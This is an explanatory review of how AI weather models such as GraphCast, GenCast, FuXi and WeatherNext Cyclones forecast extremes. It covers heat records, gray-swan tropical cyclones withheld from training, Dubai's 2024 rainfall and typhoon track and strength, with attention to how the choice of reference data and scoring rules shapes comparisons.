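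Scoring each model against its own kind of data, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids penalising it for differences between datasets, but it also means that the models are tested on different sets of records and their errors are measured against different data. Van Velthoven and colleagues separated these two effects for 2020 by using ERA5 to fix the set of records and changing only the data used to measure the errors. The table gives the RMSE of the two-day forecasts, in °C for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind.

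| Model | Heat, ERA5 | Heat, analysis | Cold, ERA5 | Cold, analysis | Wind, ERA5 | Wind, analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat and cold, the model that scores best depends on which reference a study uses. This reversal appears over all days, not just for records. For wind, HRES has the smallest error against both references, including when the analysis is also used to select the records.

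Recall also depends on the reference. HRES predicted 25% of the heat records in ERA5 but 68% of those in the analysis, while GraphCast predicted 34% and 40%. The analysis starts from a short forecast by the same numerical model as HRES, so it inherits some of the model's errors, and HRES isn't penalized for the errors they share. The AI models in this test started from ERA5 and had never trained on the analysis, so scoring them against the analysis is as unfair as scoring HRES against ERA5.

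This may also explain why Wessel and colleagues found HRES above the average of the IFS ensemble in more than 80% of heat records. They attributed the result to HRES being a single run, which does not average. But if HRES were just one more random member, it would be above the average roughly half the time, on record days as on any other. In 2022 HRES had the same 9 km grid as the analysis, while the ensemble still ran at 18 km, and HRES started from the unaltered analysis. These advantages probably account for much of the difference.

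The AI ensembles are no less sensitive to the choice of reference data. GenCast and WeatherNext 2 lost most of their lead over the IFS ensemble when measured against ERA5 instead of the analysis, and three days ahead the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records. At three and a half days, when it was daytime over most of the land, the AI ensembles were ahead again. In 2020, by contrast, an older GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the IFS ensemble with ERA5 as the reference, but was the worst of all the models against the analysis.

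Thermometer readings can partly settle the matter. Wessel and colleagues compared the ensembles with readings from 5,778 weather stations and defined records from each station's history. WeatherNext 2's Brier skill for heat records was 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead, while GenCast's was 7% and 16%. These margins are smaller than those measured against the analysis, but in the same direction. The station readings are not wholly independent, because both ERA5 and the analysis use them, but neither AI ensemble had trained on them directly.

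In raw forecasts, between 50% and 52% of station heat records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the IFS ensemble. Some of these misses occur because a thermometer measures one spot, while a forecast gives the average over a grid square. The thermometer reading is more relevant to a city deciding whether to open cooling centres, because it is closer to what people experience.

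### How far the new results reach

Wessel and colleagues tested one variable in one year, 2022, and that year's pattern of heatwaves shaped the regional results. Van Velthoven and colleagues added cold and wind but studied the same year, on a grid too coarse to capture gusts or the peak of a local storm.

The IFS ensemble of 2022 is also out of date. ECMWF halved its grid spacing to 9 km in June 2023, which should improve its temperatures in mountains and on coasts and bring it closer to the analysis. Nobody in these studies measured the size of this improvement. The statistical correction closed a little more than half of the gap to WeatherNext 2 in the Brier score for records, which gives a rough idea of what removing steady errors can achieve. The finer grid could bring improvements that the correction cannot, but the AI models have also improved since 2022.

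Some of the records in the study by Wessel and colleagues may not have been new to the AI models. The study defined records against the extremes of 1979 to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021, so it may have learned from heat between 2018 and 2021 that exceeded those extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by extending the record period to 2021. WeatherNext 2 still beat the IFS ensemble on heat records by 21% two days ahead, measured against ERA5.

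### Which of the original claims survive

The finding that single AI forecasts are too mild has held up best. Uncorrected forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi contain too few records and make them too weak, and Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same when they repeated the study. On their grid, ERA5 contained 7,754 cases of record heat in 2020. Two days ahead, HRES forecast 5,489 and the three AI models between 3,888 and 4,728. At longer lead times, some forecasts contained almost no extremes. Ten days ahead, FuXi predicted 38 cases of record wind, against 2,676 in ERA5. A forecaster who reads these maps without correction will miss events, even if statistical methods could later extract useful information from them.

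For single forecasts, HRES also had smaller errors than the AI models on observed wind records with every combination of reference data. This result is less firm when both models in a comparison had predicted the record, because the AI models then did better against ERA5 and the results against the analysis were mixed.

HRES is better than single AI forecasts of heat and cold only at short lead times and when both are scored against ECMWF's analysis. The AI models do better when scored against ERA5. A study that scores each model against its own reference cannot show which was closer to the real temperature.

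The claim that AI forecasts have a hidden ceiling also goes beyond the evidence. Their errors grow with the margin by which a record is broken, but an ideal forecast of the average would show the same growth, so this pattern neither proves nor rules out a ceiling. The errors of HRES grow much less with the margin, which still needs an explanation. The closeness of HRES to its own reference may be only part of the reason.

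AI ensembles do not consistently share this weakness. For heat and cold in 2022, they usually did better than the numerical ensemble, but several did worse on heat records when scored against a different kind of data from the kind they had last trained on. For wind, the result depends on the model and the lead time.

None of these tests shows directly how an AI model behaves outside its training data, because a local record may be ordinary weather elsewhere.

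## Events more extreme than the training data

Researchers can test how an AI model behaves outside its training data by deleting the strongest events from the archive, retraining the model and comparing its forecasts of such events with those of a copy trained on the full archive. This comparison avoids most of the scoring problems in tests on records, such as errors that would grow with the margin of a record even in an ideal forecast of the average. Averaging and the choice of test days affect both copies, so any difference between their forecasts comes from the missing events.

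### Cyclones withheld from training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran this test on the first FourCastNet, which takes much less computing to train than Pangu-Weather or GraphCast. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record. They measured a cyclone's strength by the sea-level air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. To create artificial gray swans, they deleted from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 every state in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. In ERA5, 988 hPa is roughly the pressure of a Category 3 storm on the five-category American hurricane scale, so the remaining tropical storms were mostly of Categories 1 and 2.

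The deletion removed a quarter of the data, and that alone might make a model worse. As a control, Sun and colleagues trained another version without a random quarter of the data, but with all the strong cyclones. For two more versions, they removed only the strong cyclones of one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random parameters, for 25 networks in all. Each network took about a week to train on four AI chips.

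Sun and colleagues tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that met their definition of Category 5, a pressure in ERA5 that stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. More storms reached Category 5 in reality, but many of them are too weak in ERA5. Each network forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
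| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Without a random quarter | About the same |
| Without any strong tropical cyclones | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Without strong western Pacific cyclones | Storms there strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Without strong North Atlantic cyclones | Storms there also strengthen |

In September 2023 the winds of Hurricane Lee increased by 85 mph (about 140 km/h) in 24 hours. When the training data included strong cyclones, nearly all the forecasts had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, but about a day late. When the training data didn't include them, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days.

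The other storms gave the same result. When a forecast began a day before the storm strengthened past 988 hPa, the version trained without strong cyclones captured some of the first day's strengthening, but the forecast strengthening then slowed sharply. When the forecast began a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, the storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, and the network forecast that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

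A forecaster using this version would have seen a moderate storm approaching, with no sign that the forecast was wrong. The usual checks would not have revealed the problem either, because the version trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others for global weather, tropical weather and cyclones of Categories 1 and 2. It also forecast the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well, because a track depends mostly on the surrounding winds, which are not unusual.

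Sun and colleagues also asked whether the network failed because it had not learned the physics of cyclones. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the inward push of the pressure difference in a cyclone nearly balances the outward forces on the circling air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the speed of the circling wind, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 obey this balance. The forecasts did not obey it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. The version trained on all the data was far better at forecasting Category 5 storms, but its forecasts followed the balance no more closely. Sun and colleagues therefore attribute the other version's failure on these storms mainly to the lack of strong cyclones in its training data, and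 doubt that imposing the balance would fix it.

The experiment's design may make the limit look stricter than it would be with a real archive. Sun and colleagues also deleted the two states before each strong one, because part of FourCastNet's training uses two steps. Whenever a remaining tropical storm was at, say, 992 hPa, its pressure stayed above 988 hPa for the next 12 hours. The network therefore had evidence that storms stop strengthening at this point, and none of what happens beyond it. A real archive lacks only the storms that have not yet occurred, and it includes many that strengthened past all the lower thresholds.

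### Learning from storms elsewhere

The two versions trained without strong cyclones from one ocean did much better there than the version trained without strong cyclones from any ocean. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, the version trained without that ocean's strong storms matched the one trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues suggest that it may have done worse on the others because it trained on fewer strong storms, since about half of those in the full training data came from the western Pacific.

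All the training sets included many mid-latitude lows below 988 hPa, but these did not help the network forecast strong tropical cyclones. Mid-latitude lows draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from the heat released by condensing water. Winds also rise much more steadily with falling pressure in a tropical cyclone than in a mid-latitude low. The network could apply what it had learned in one place to another, but only between storms that work in the same way.

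### Dubai's rain of April 2024

The storm that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024 was a real test case for AI weather models. According to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, one gauge recorded 259.5 mm in 24 hours, reportedly a national record. Dubai Airport had 144 mm, as much as it normally gets in a year and a half.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, examined GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi forecasts of the April 2024 rain in Dubai. They averaged the rain over a box 100 km wide around the city. In ERA5 the box received 60 mm in 12 hours, nearly twice the 33 mm maximum in the models' training data. GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm at the right time five days ahead, and GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi forecast only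 about 25 mm five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead.

The models were trained on ERA5's rainfall data, which are unreliable, and these figures measure their forecasts against the same data. ECMWF's numerical model also forecast the storm well, so the case does not show that AI models are better.

A model could produce such a forecast in two ways. It could learn from weaker storms near Dubai and extrapolate to a stronger one. It could also learn from equally strong storms of the same type in other regions, which Sun and colleagues call translocation.

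Most of the researchers' evidence supports translocation. The rain came from a mid-latitude low that had moved unusually far south. Wind and humidity around Dubai were each within their past range, though together they carried more moisture north than at any time in the local training data. But between 20° and 50° north, the training data included many storms of this type with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. Sun and colleagues also calculated which parts of the globe influenced a six-hour rain forecast for Dubai. GraphCast drew on the whole world and AIFS on a broad band of latitudes, though this shows only that the models could have learned from distant storms.

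They then capped rainfall at 30 mm in 12 hours in the training data for all storms of the same type outside the Dubai area, and trained GraphCast further on the altered data for 2008 to 2017. The forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, even though the local data had not changed. A model that had extrapolated from local storms should have kept its forecast. The model still placed the low correctly, its global accuracy in 72 test forecasts barely changed, and its tropical rainfall stayed about the same.

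This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast depended on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the experiment capped the storms' rain instead of removing the storms. GraphCast therefore learned, falsely, that strong, moist storms produce only 30 mm. Training GraphCast from the start without these storms would match the cyclone experiment more closely, but nobody has done so. Sun and colleagues say it would have taken too much computing.

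Sun and colleagues also looked for extrapolation in the five heaviest rainfalls of this type between 2020 and 2023. Each brought roughly 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, less than the wettest storm in GraphCast's training data. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast peaks of only 30 to 60 mm. A model that underestimates events within the range of its training data seems unlikely to forecast stronger ones correctly. But part of the shortfall comes from blurring, which also explains why FuXi did so much better on Dubai one day ahead than five. Sun and colleagues accept that the blurring could have hidden some ability to extrapolate.

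### Forecasts in a warmer climate

Researchers can also add warming to the starting state of a past event and compare an AI forecast with a physical model's. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) describes such a test on the 2017 storm at Oroville Dam in California. With future warming added, two models of the FourCastNet family lost almost all of its effect within 24 hours. In a milder test comparing the present climate with a cooler past one, the AI models again showed a weaker effect than the physical model, especially over land.

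AI models may still give useful short forecasts in a changed climate. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, found that the models kept fairly robust skill in the first days. In longer runs, according to *WIND* (2026), models that start from a warmer state drift back towards the climate of their training years. *WIND* tested a remedy that corrects the average temperature and moisture at every step. This kept the atmosphere warm, but only because the correction imposes that warmth, so the result does not show whether the simulated storms and heatwaves are realistic.

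*Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) reports that AI weather and climate models already produce temperatures that are too low for recent years, which are warmer than most of their training data.

NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google, calculates the large-scale movement of air with physical equations and uses a neural network for processes such as clouds and convection. It forecast the extreme temperatures of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave two, four and six days ahead but missed them at ten days, according to *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025). *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves* (2024) repeated the event with mid-century warming added. NeuralGCM retained the added warming, and a physical climate model's result fell near the middle of NeuralGCM's ensemble. Both models assumed today's interactions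 between land and air, so the test may have missed extra heating from drier soils.

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports 34-year runs of NeuralGCM with the sea surface 1, 2 or 4 degrees warmer, eight at each level. Six of the eight runs stayed stable at 1 degree, six at 2 degrees and four at 4 degrees. The simulated climate drifted, and at 4 degrees the results were unrealistic. Physical equations cover only part of the model, and the neural network that does the rest had learned from the present climate. The developers expect the model to need training on simulations of warmer climates, and probably more physics.

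### Adding simulated extremes to the training data

Developers can give rare events more weight in training, but this does not help with events missing from the training data. Sun and colleagues therefore propose adding strong storms simulated by physical models. They think AI-generated storms are less promising, because researchers have not shown that such storms stay realistic beyond the training data, and training AI models repeatedly on their own output makes them worse.

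An ordinary simulation rarely produces an extreme event, so most of the computing goes to ordinary weather. Rare-event sampling reduces this waste by starting many simulations, stopping those that are not heading towards an extreme, and making slightly altered copies of those that are. An AI model can quickly estimate which simulations to stop and which to copy. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) used an AI model in this way to sample heatwaves in a climate model.

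Another method starts from real storms. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a weather model that let them calculate how each small change in the starting state affects the outcome. They searched for changes that would turn Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm like Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. Small changes produced a similar track and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The paper also reports similar cases for four other hurricanes.

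AI models trained on simulated events can learn the simulator's errors. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) compared versions of one AI climate model trained on different data. The versions trained on a physical model reproduced its excess of hot days, while the version trained on ERA5 had about as many hot days as ERA5. A weather model trained on artificial typhoons could likewise learn the errors in those typhoons. Sun and colleagues also warn that inserting such storms into realistic global weather may cause unphysical forecasts.

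Better data on real storms may also help. WeatherNext Cyclones, Google DeepMind's cyclone model, trains on a cyclone database as well as on analyses, according to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. A database of observed storms can include peak winds that ERA5 smooths out, so it extends the range of the training data without simulation.

Another kind of hybrid uses a physical model to forecast the extreme itself. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes how researchers studying the North China floods of July 2023 used Pangu-Weather's forecasts to supply the surrounding weather for a regional numerical model. The regional model gave useful forecasts of areas with 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when it used an American global numerical forecast. This is only one flood, but the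 method does not require the AI model's training data to include such heavy rain.

### Current ensembles

Sun and colleagues expect their cyclone result to hold for newer models, including ensembles, because these also learn only from past weather. A network trained on the CRPS or by diffusion doesn't average the possible outcomes, but it still learns their range from the archive. If no storm in the archive had a central pressure below 988 hPa, an ensemble could learn that the chance of such a storm is close to zero.

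The evidence on record heat at least shows that ensembles can forecast temperatures above the local record. Van Velthoven and colleagues examined two-day forecasts of temperatures more than two standard deviations above the old record. On average, two of the AI ensembles gave such heat about two thirds of the correct probability, and the other two gave it more than twice the correct probability. The IFS ensemble gave it eight times the correct probability. The sample was small, and the AI models may have learned from similar heat in other places.

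Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast and FGN outperformed the IFS ensemble by a wider margin around tropical cyclones than globally. But both models were trained on data that included many strong cyclones, so this result also does not show whether they can forecast events more extreme than those in their training data.

A rainfall generator called StormGen gives the most direct evidence that a generative model can produce events more extreme than its training data. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), researchers withheld the 96 storms with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each storm from its initial rainfall, and many fell in the range excluded from training. However, the researchers had instructed it to produce an extreme storm, whereas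 a forecasting model would have to predict that the storm would be extreme. The gap in the training data was also probably smaller than in the cyclone experiment, which excluded all cyclones of Category 3 and above.

The clearest test would repeat the cyclone experiment with a current ensemble. Researchers would train one version without strong cyclones, a second without an equal amount of other data, and a third with simulated strong cyclones in place of the real ones. They would then score all tropical storms, including those that stayed weak, with the threshold-weighted CRPS, so that a model could not improve its score by exaggerating. The main obstacle is computing time. Training the 25 FourCastNet networks took about 700 chip-days, whereas training GraphCast 25 times with the original amount of compute would take about 22,000.

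Sun and colleagues suggest an alternative that needs less computing and uses a long climate simulation as the truth. *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (2025) applied this design to a network that generates maps of heat extremes. The researchers trained it on 36 years, about the length of the ERA5 record, from a 1,000-year simulation and tested it on 660 held-out years. They repeated the test with six different 36-year periods. Applied to a forecasting model, this design would provide many unseen extremes and avoid the artificial cut-off at 988 hPa, because each short period would have its own natural record. Simulations of this length usually run on grids too coarse for a Category 5 cyclone, so the method suits heatwaves better than typhoons.

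## Forecasting the track and strength of typhoons

AI models are much better at forecasting where a typhoon will go than how strong it will become. Air currents hundreds or thousands of kilometres wide carry the storm along, and most AI models represent these currents well. A model that gets the surrounding highs and lows right usually gets the track right too. Strength depends mainly on the core, a ring of thunderstorms around the calm eye. The core is often only a few tens of kilometres across, and most AI models represent it poorly.

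### Why the storms come out too weak

On a 0.25-degree grid, each value stands for a square about 28 km wide. Suppose that a typhoon's strongest winds, 60 metres per second, blow in a band 10 km wide, with winds of 35 on either side. The average over a square that contains the band is

(10 × 60 + 18 × 35) / 28 ≈ 44 metres per second

On a grid with 28 km spacing, a Category 4 storm on the American scale appears as a Category 2. The same grid represents the currents that steer the storm almost fully, because they change little over 28 km.

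Numerical models need fine grids for the same reason. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, HAFS, an American hurricane model, uses a 6 km grid for its region and a 2 km grid that moves with the storm. This takes so much computing that HAFS covers only one region and gives a single forecast.

Training also makes AI models underestimate the strength of typhoons. The ERA5 data they learn from underestimates the winds of cyclones, and a network trained to minimise squared error blurs a storm whose position is uncertain. Blurring lowers the peak wind but has little effect on the track, because the centre of the storm stays near the middle of its possible positions.

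Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues (2026) explain in *TCBench*, a set of standard tests for cyclone forecasts, that the heat available from the ocean and the temperature of the air above it set an upper limit on a storm's strength. Few storms reach that limit, because winds that change with height can push dry air into the core and the storm can draw up cold water from deeper in the ocean. Most AI models forecast only the atmosphere, so they cannot follow how a storm cools the sea beneath it.

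### Finding a storm in a forecast

A global model produces maps, and researchers need a tracking program to find the storms in them. For several models, Gomez and colleagues used TempestExtremes, which identifies a tropical cyclone by two criteria. Sea-level pressure must rise by at least 2 hPa within 5.5 degrees of the centre, and the air higher up must be warmer over the centre than around it. The program checks this warmth using the thickness of the layer between 300 and 500 hPa, because warm air takes up more room. It then links the centres on successive maps into a track and takes the highest wind within 2 degrees of the centre as the storm's strength.

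The papers that introduced Pangu-Weather and GraphCast both reported smaller track errors than HRES. These results were hard to compare because Pangu-Weather's developers wrote their own tracking program, while GraphCast's chose the program that worked best for each model they compared. Later tests under common rules have mostly supported the claims about tracks.

Gomez and colleagues tested AI and numerical models on the storms of 2023. At most lead times, every model predicted storm tracks better than two simple baselines, one that assumes the storm will keep its current motion and one that applies the average movement of past storms in the same ocean. Google's cyclone model had the smallest track errors at most lead times, and GenCast did about as well as the IFS ensemble.

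Nearly all the models forecast strength worse than the simple baselines for about the first three days, and better after that. GEFS, the American numerical ensemble, remained among the best, and Google's cyclone model was clearly ahead.

A major limitation of these rankings is that Gomez and colleagues scored each model only on the storms it forecast, so the scores cover different sets of storms. Only AIFS produced a usable forecast in more than half of the cases, probably because the models struggle to represent weak storms, which the tracking program then fails to find. A model that misses weak and doubtful storms may therefore look better than it is.

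### How well ensembles place a storm

Researchers usually score an ensemble's track by the average position of its members, but the average can hide important differences between them. In forecasts of Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, for example, the members of the IFS ensemble split into separate groups, which no single position can represent.

Chalumeau and colleagues, who work at French research institutes and the insurer AXA, therefore scored all the members' forecast positions together. They placed a smooth probability distribution around each member's storm centre, added these distributions into a map, and took the value p at the storm's actual position. The score is −ln p, averaged over lead times, and a lower score is better. They chose 178 cyclones that reached at least 64 knots, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. Each forecast began about 12 hours before the storm's first wind record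 and ran for 15 days with about 50 members.

The 2025 comparison covered the IFS ensemble and two Google models, the fine-tuned GenCast and WeatherNext 2, which uses functional generative networks (FGN). Every model had enough ensemble members with a storm to be scored on 41 of the 53 storms. FGN beat the IFS ensemble on about 90% of these 41, and GenCast beat it on 78%. The average scores, where lower is better, were 12.13 for FGN, 12.55 for GenCast and 13.06 for the IFS ensemble. The score is logarithmic, so the gap of 0.93 between FGN and the IFS ensemble means that FGN typically gave about 2.5 times as much probability to the storm's true position.

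The margin was much smaller for storms from 2021 to 2023, on which Chalumeau and colleagues tested versions of the models trained only on ERA5. GenCast beat the IFS ensemble on 68% of 106 storms, and FourCastNet 3 did so on 58%. Comparing the two periods does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the storms and the numerical ensemble also changed.

All 178 storms in the test were real, so it could not penalise a model for forecasting storms that never formed. It also left out ensemble members without a storm when scoring positions. This omission probably didn't favour FGN, because in 2025 the tracking program found the right storm in 79% of FGN's members and 66% of the IFS ensemble's.

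### Choosing the starting errors

A deterministic AI model can also produce a good ensemble of tracks if the starting states differ in the right way. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A Synergistic Approach*, did this with FuXi. They looked for the small disturbance δ to the starting state x₀ that would change the forecast most:

maximise ‖M(x₀ + δ) − M(x₀)‖, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

M stands for running FuXi half a day ahead, and ε limits the disturbance to a size that errors in the starting state could plausibly have. The left-hand side measures the change in wind energy around the storm. The first disturbance was the strongest one found, and each later one, up to 15, was the strongest among those unrelated to the earlier ones. Adding and subtracting each disturbance gave 30 altered forecasts, or 31 forecasts including the unaltered one.

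ECMWF also looks for fast-growing disturbances, but its method assumes that small errors grow in proportion to their size. The method of Li and colleagues drops that assumption. The search would be laborious in a numerical model, but it is easier in a neural network because the software that trains the network can also calculate how each change to the starting conditions affects the forecast.

They made 91 forecasts of 62 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023, 35 in the western North Pacific and 27 in the North Atlantic. Du (2026), in *Chinese researchers develop AI-driven system to improve typhoon track forecasts*, describes all 62 as typhoon cases. However, cyclones only had to reach tropical-storm strength to be included, so some never became typhoons.

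Up to 12 hours ahead, the FuXi ensemble and the 51-member IFS ensemble were about equally accurate. From 24 hours to five days, the FuXi ensemble was more accurate, with an average track error up to 32% smaller and a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for position up to 29% lower. The IFS ensemble tended to move storms too slowly and too far to the left of their path, while FuXi's errors had almost no consistent direction. The results were similar in both oceans.

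FuXi's ensemble was slightly worse than the IFS ensemble at distinguishing the places a storm would hit from those it would miss, which matters for warnings. Li and colleagues attribute this to the smoothing that comes from training on squared error.

The comparison was fairer than many that use ERA5. Li and colleagues started from a 12-hour FuXi forecast that began from ERA5, rather than from ERA5 itself, so no observation made after the official start time could enter. A weather service still could not run the system this way, because ERA5 is not available in real time. The IFS ensemble also had an 18 km grid during most of the test years, instead of today's 9 km. The test covers only tracks, and Duan Wansuo, one of the project's leaders, told Du that the team hopes to improve strength forecasts later.

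### Weak storms with a realistic structure

AI models that forecast a typhoon's position more accurately can still forecast winds that are too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues found that in 2025 the peak winds of both FGN and GenCast were too low at short and medium lead times compared with ECMWF's analysis, while those of the IFS ensemble stayed within 10% of it. They took FGN's winds from the ordinary maps of WeatherNext 2, not from Google's specialised cyclone forecasts.

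One comparison separated strength from placement by outlining the areas where each model had its own strongest tenth of winds and checking the outlines against those in the analysis. A model whose winds are all 20% too low gets the same outline as one with correct winds. FGN matched the analysis best at nearly all lead times, followed by GenCast and then the IFS ensemble.

Chalumeau and colleagues ranked all the forecast storms by maximum wind and by central pressure, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of −1 means that storms with stronger winds have lower pressure without exception. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 for the analysis.

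Rankings do not show whether the wind is right for a given pressure. But they suggest that the models' storms are consistently too weak, and developers can reduce a consistent error by changing the training or correcting the forecast afterwards.

### What rollout training does to a storm

*Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* (Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues, 2026), a study by ECMWF and two Belgian institutions, tested whether rollout training itself weakens storms. In rollout training, the network learns from several forecast steps in a row. The researchers trained three models with nearly the same design as AIFS. The first was only pre-trained on ERA5, in single six-hour steps. The second was also fine-tuned on operational analyses with rollouts of up to 72 hours, like the operational AIFS. The third was fine-tuned in the same way, but only in single steps.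 The team ran all three from ECMWF's operational analysis and compared the forecasts with the best tracks of 2022 to 2024.

| Model | Track | Strength (central pressure) | Cyclone Mocha, four days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | About as good as the numerical model | Much too weak from 12 hours on | not given |
| Fine-tuning with rollout | Much better than the numerical model | Far too weak | 971 hPa |
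| Fine-tuning without rollout | Keeps most of the improvement | Level with the numerical model, better after 36 hours | 946 hPa |
| ECMWF's numerical model | Baseline | Baseline | 959 hPa |

Cyclone Mocha struck Myanmar in May 2023. About a day before landfall, its central pressure was 944 hPa. The model without rollout was off by only 2 hPa, while the model with rollout was off by 27 hPa. Away from the centre, the pressure map from the model without rollout looked much like the numerical one, so the deeper centre it predicted had not distorted the rest of the storm.

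Rollout has this effect because averaging lowers the squared error only when the outcome is uncertain. A storm's position six hours ahead is almost certain, so spreading the storm out barely reduces the error. Three days ahead, the storm could be in many grid squares, so a network trained on 72-hour rollouts can lower its error by flattening the storm.

The model without rollout was less accurate than the one with it on the 500 hPa height, the usual measure of large-scale weather, especially later in the forecast. It was still more accurate than the numerical model, and it predicted the strongest highs and lows of all the models. A weather service that wants one model for everything has to choose how much general accuracy to give up for better typhoon forecasts.

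Philippé and colleagues measured strength by pressure, which varies more smoothly around the centre than wind does. Their result shows that training on squared error does not by itself make a model's storms too weak, contrary to what many researchers had assumed, but a 28 km grid would still average out the narrow band of strongest winds.

### WeatherNext Cyclones

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in August 2026, forecasts the global atmosphere in six-hour steps with functional generative networks. At each step it also produces maps that describe cyclones, so it doesn't read their strength off a wind map.

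The developers made the training examples for these maps from IBTrACS, an international archive of best tracks with nearly 5,000 storms. One map shows where a storm is present, as a smooth blob around its recorded position. Others give its maximum wind, its central pressure and the distance that winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots reach in each quadrant. These property maps have values only near recorded storms, and their blank areas do not count in training. The network therefore learns how strong a storm would be if one were at a given place, separately from whether a storm is there. In a forecast, a tracking program follows the blob from step to step and reads the storm's properties at its centre.

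The network thus predicts strength as a number that it calculates from all the surrounding weather. It learned to do this from best tracks, which include the peak winds that ERA5 smooths out. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that even a smaller version with a 111 km grid does well, and that it is still unclear why such coarse data suffice. Gomez and colleagues describe an older American method, SHIPS, which has long estimated hurricane strength by applying a statistical formula to averages of the surrounding conditions.

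The main test covered 2023 and 2024. For each year, the developers retrained the model on data up to the end of the previous year, as a weather service would. On average, its three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind extent were as good as the two-day forecasts of the best earlier models. At the pace of the past 20 years, that improvement would take about a decade. In a year-by-year comparison up to 2025, the model's three-day errors were around 100 km for position and 11 knots for strength.

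The developers compared their model mainly with the IFS ensemble for track, and with HAFS for strength and wind extent. The comparison also included GenCast, with its winds corrected by a formula that links wind to pressure. The developers had HAFS forecasts only for the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific, and the 2025 test covered only those two basins because the best tracks for other oceans were still provisional. For typhoons in the western Pacific, the comparison therefore includes neither HAFS nor the 2025 season.

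### The referees' objections

*Nature* published the referees' reports and Google's replies with the paper. One objection was that the model's cyclone forecasts don't affect its weather forecasts. The model uses its weather maps, but not its cyclone maps, as input for the next step. The first referee argued that this makes the system a good global model with a diagnostic tool attached, and asked why Google had trained the two together.

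The researchers replied that a separate tool could learn only from the roughly 5,000 recorded storms, whereas a joint model can also use what it has learned from decades of global weather. They added two experiments, which showed that joint training greatly reduced the error in strength compared with reading the strength off the weather maps. It also improved the tracks that a conventional tracking program found in those maps, so learning about cyclones had improved the weather forecast itself.

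The same referee doubted that a network trained to get each place right separately would produce consistent weather. The researchers replied by showing that the model beat GenCast on averages over larger areas and on quantities that combine several variables. Its mix of large and small features also closely matched that of the analyses. The researchers acknowledged minor artefacts.

Another criticism was that the paper compared the average of 50 ensemble members with a single HAFS forecast. Averaging removes random errors, so it gives the ensemble an advantage even if the underlying model is no better. The researchers concede this "systematic advantage" in the supplement to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. They added a comparison with individual members, and defended the average as the natural single forecast from an ensemble.

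The third referee raised a problem that also affects the results of Gomez and colleagues. Following the rules of the US National Hurricane Center, the main scores count only the cases in which every model predicts a storm and a storm exists. A model that misses many storms but forecasts the rest well would therefore score highly. The referee asked Google to report how many storms each model detected. The paper does include separate tests that cover all forecast storms and penalise false alarms and missed storms.

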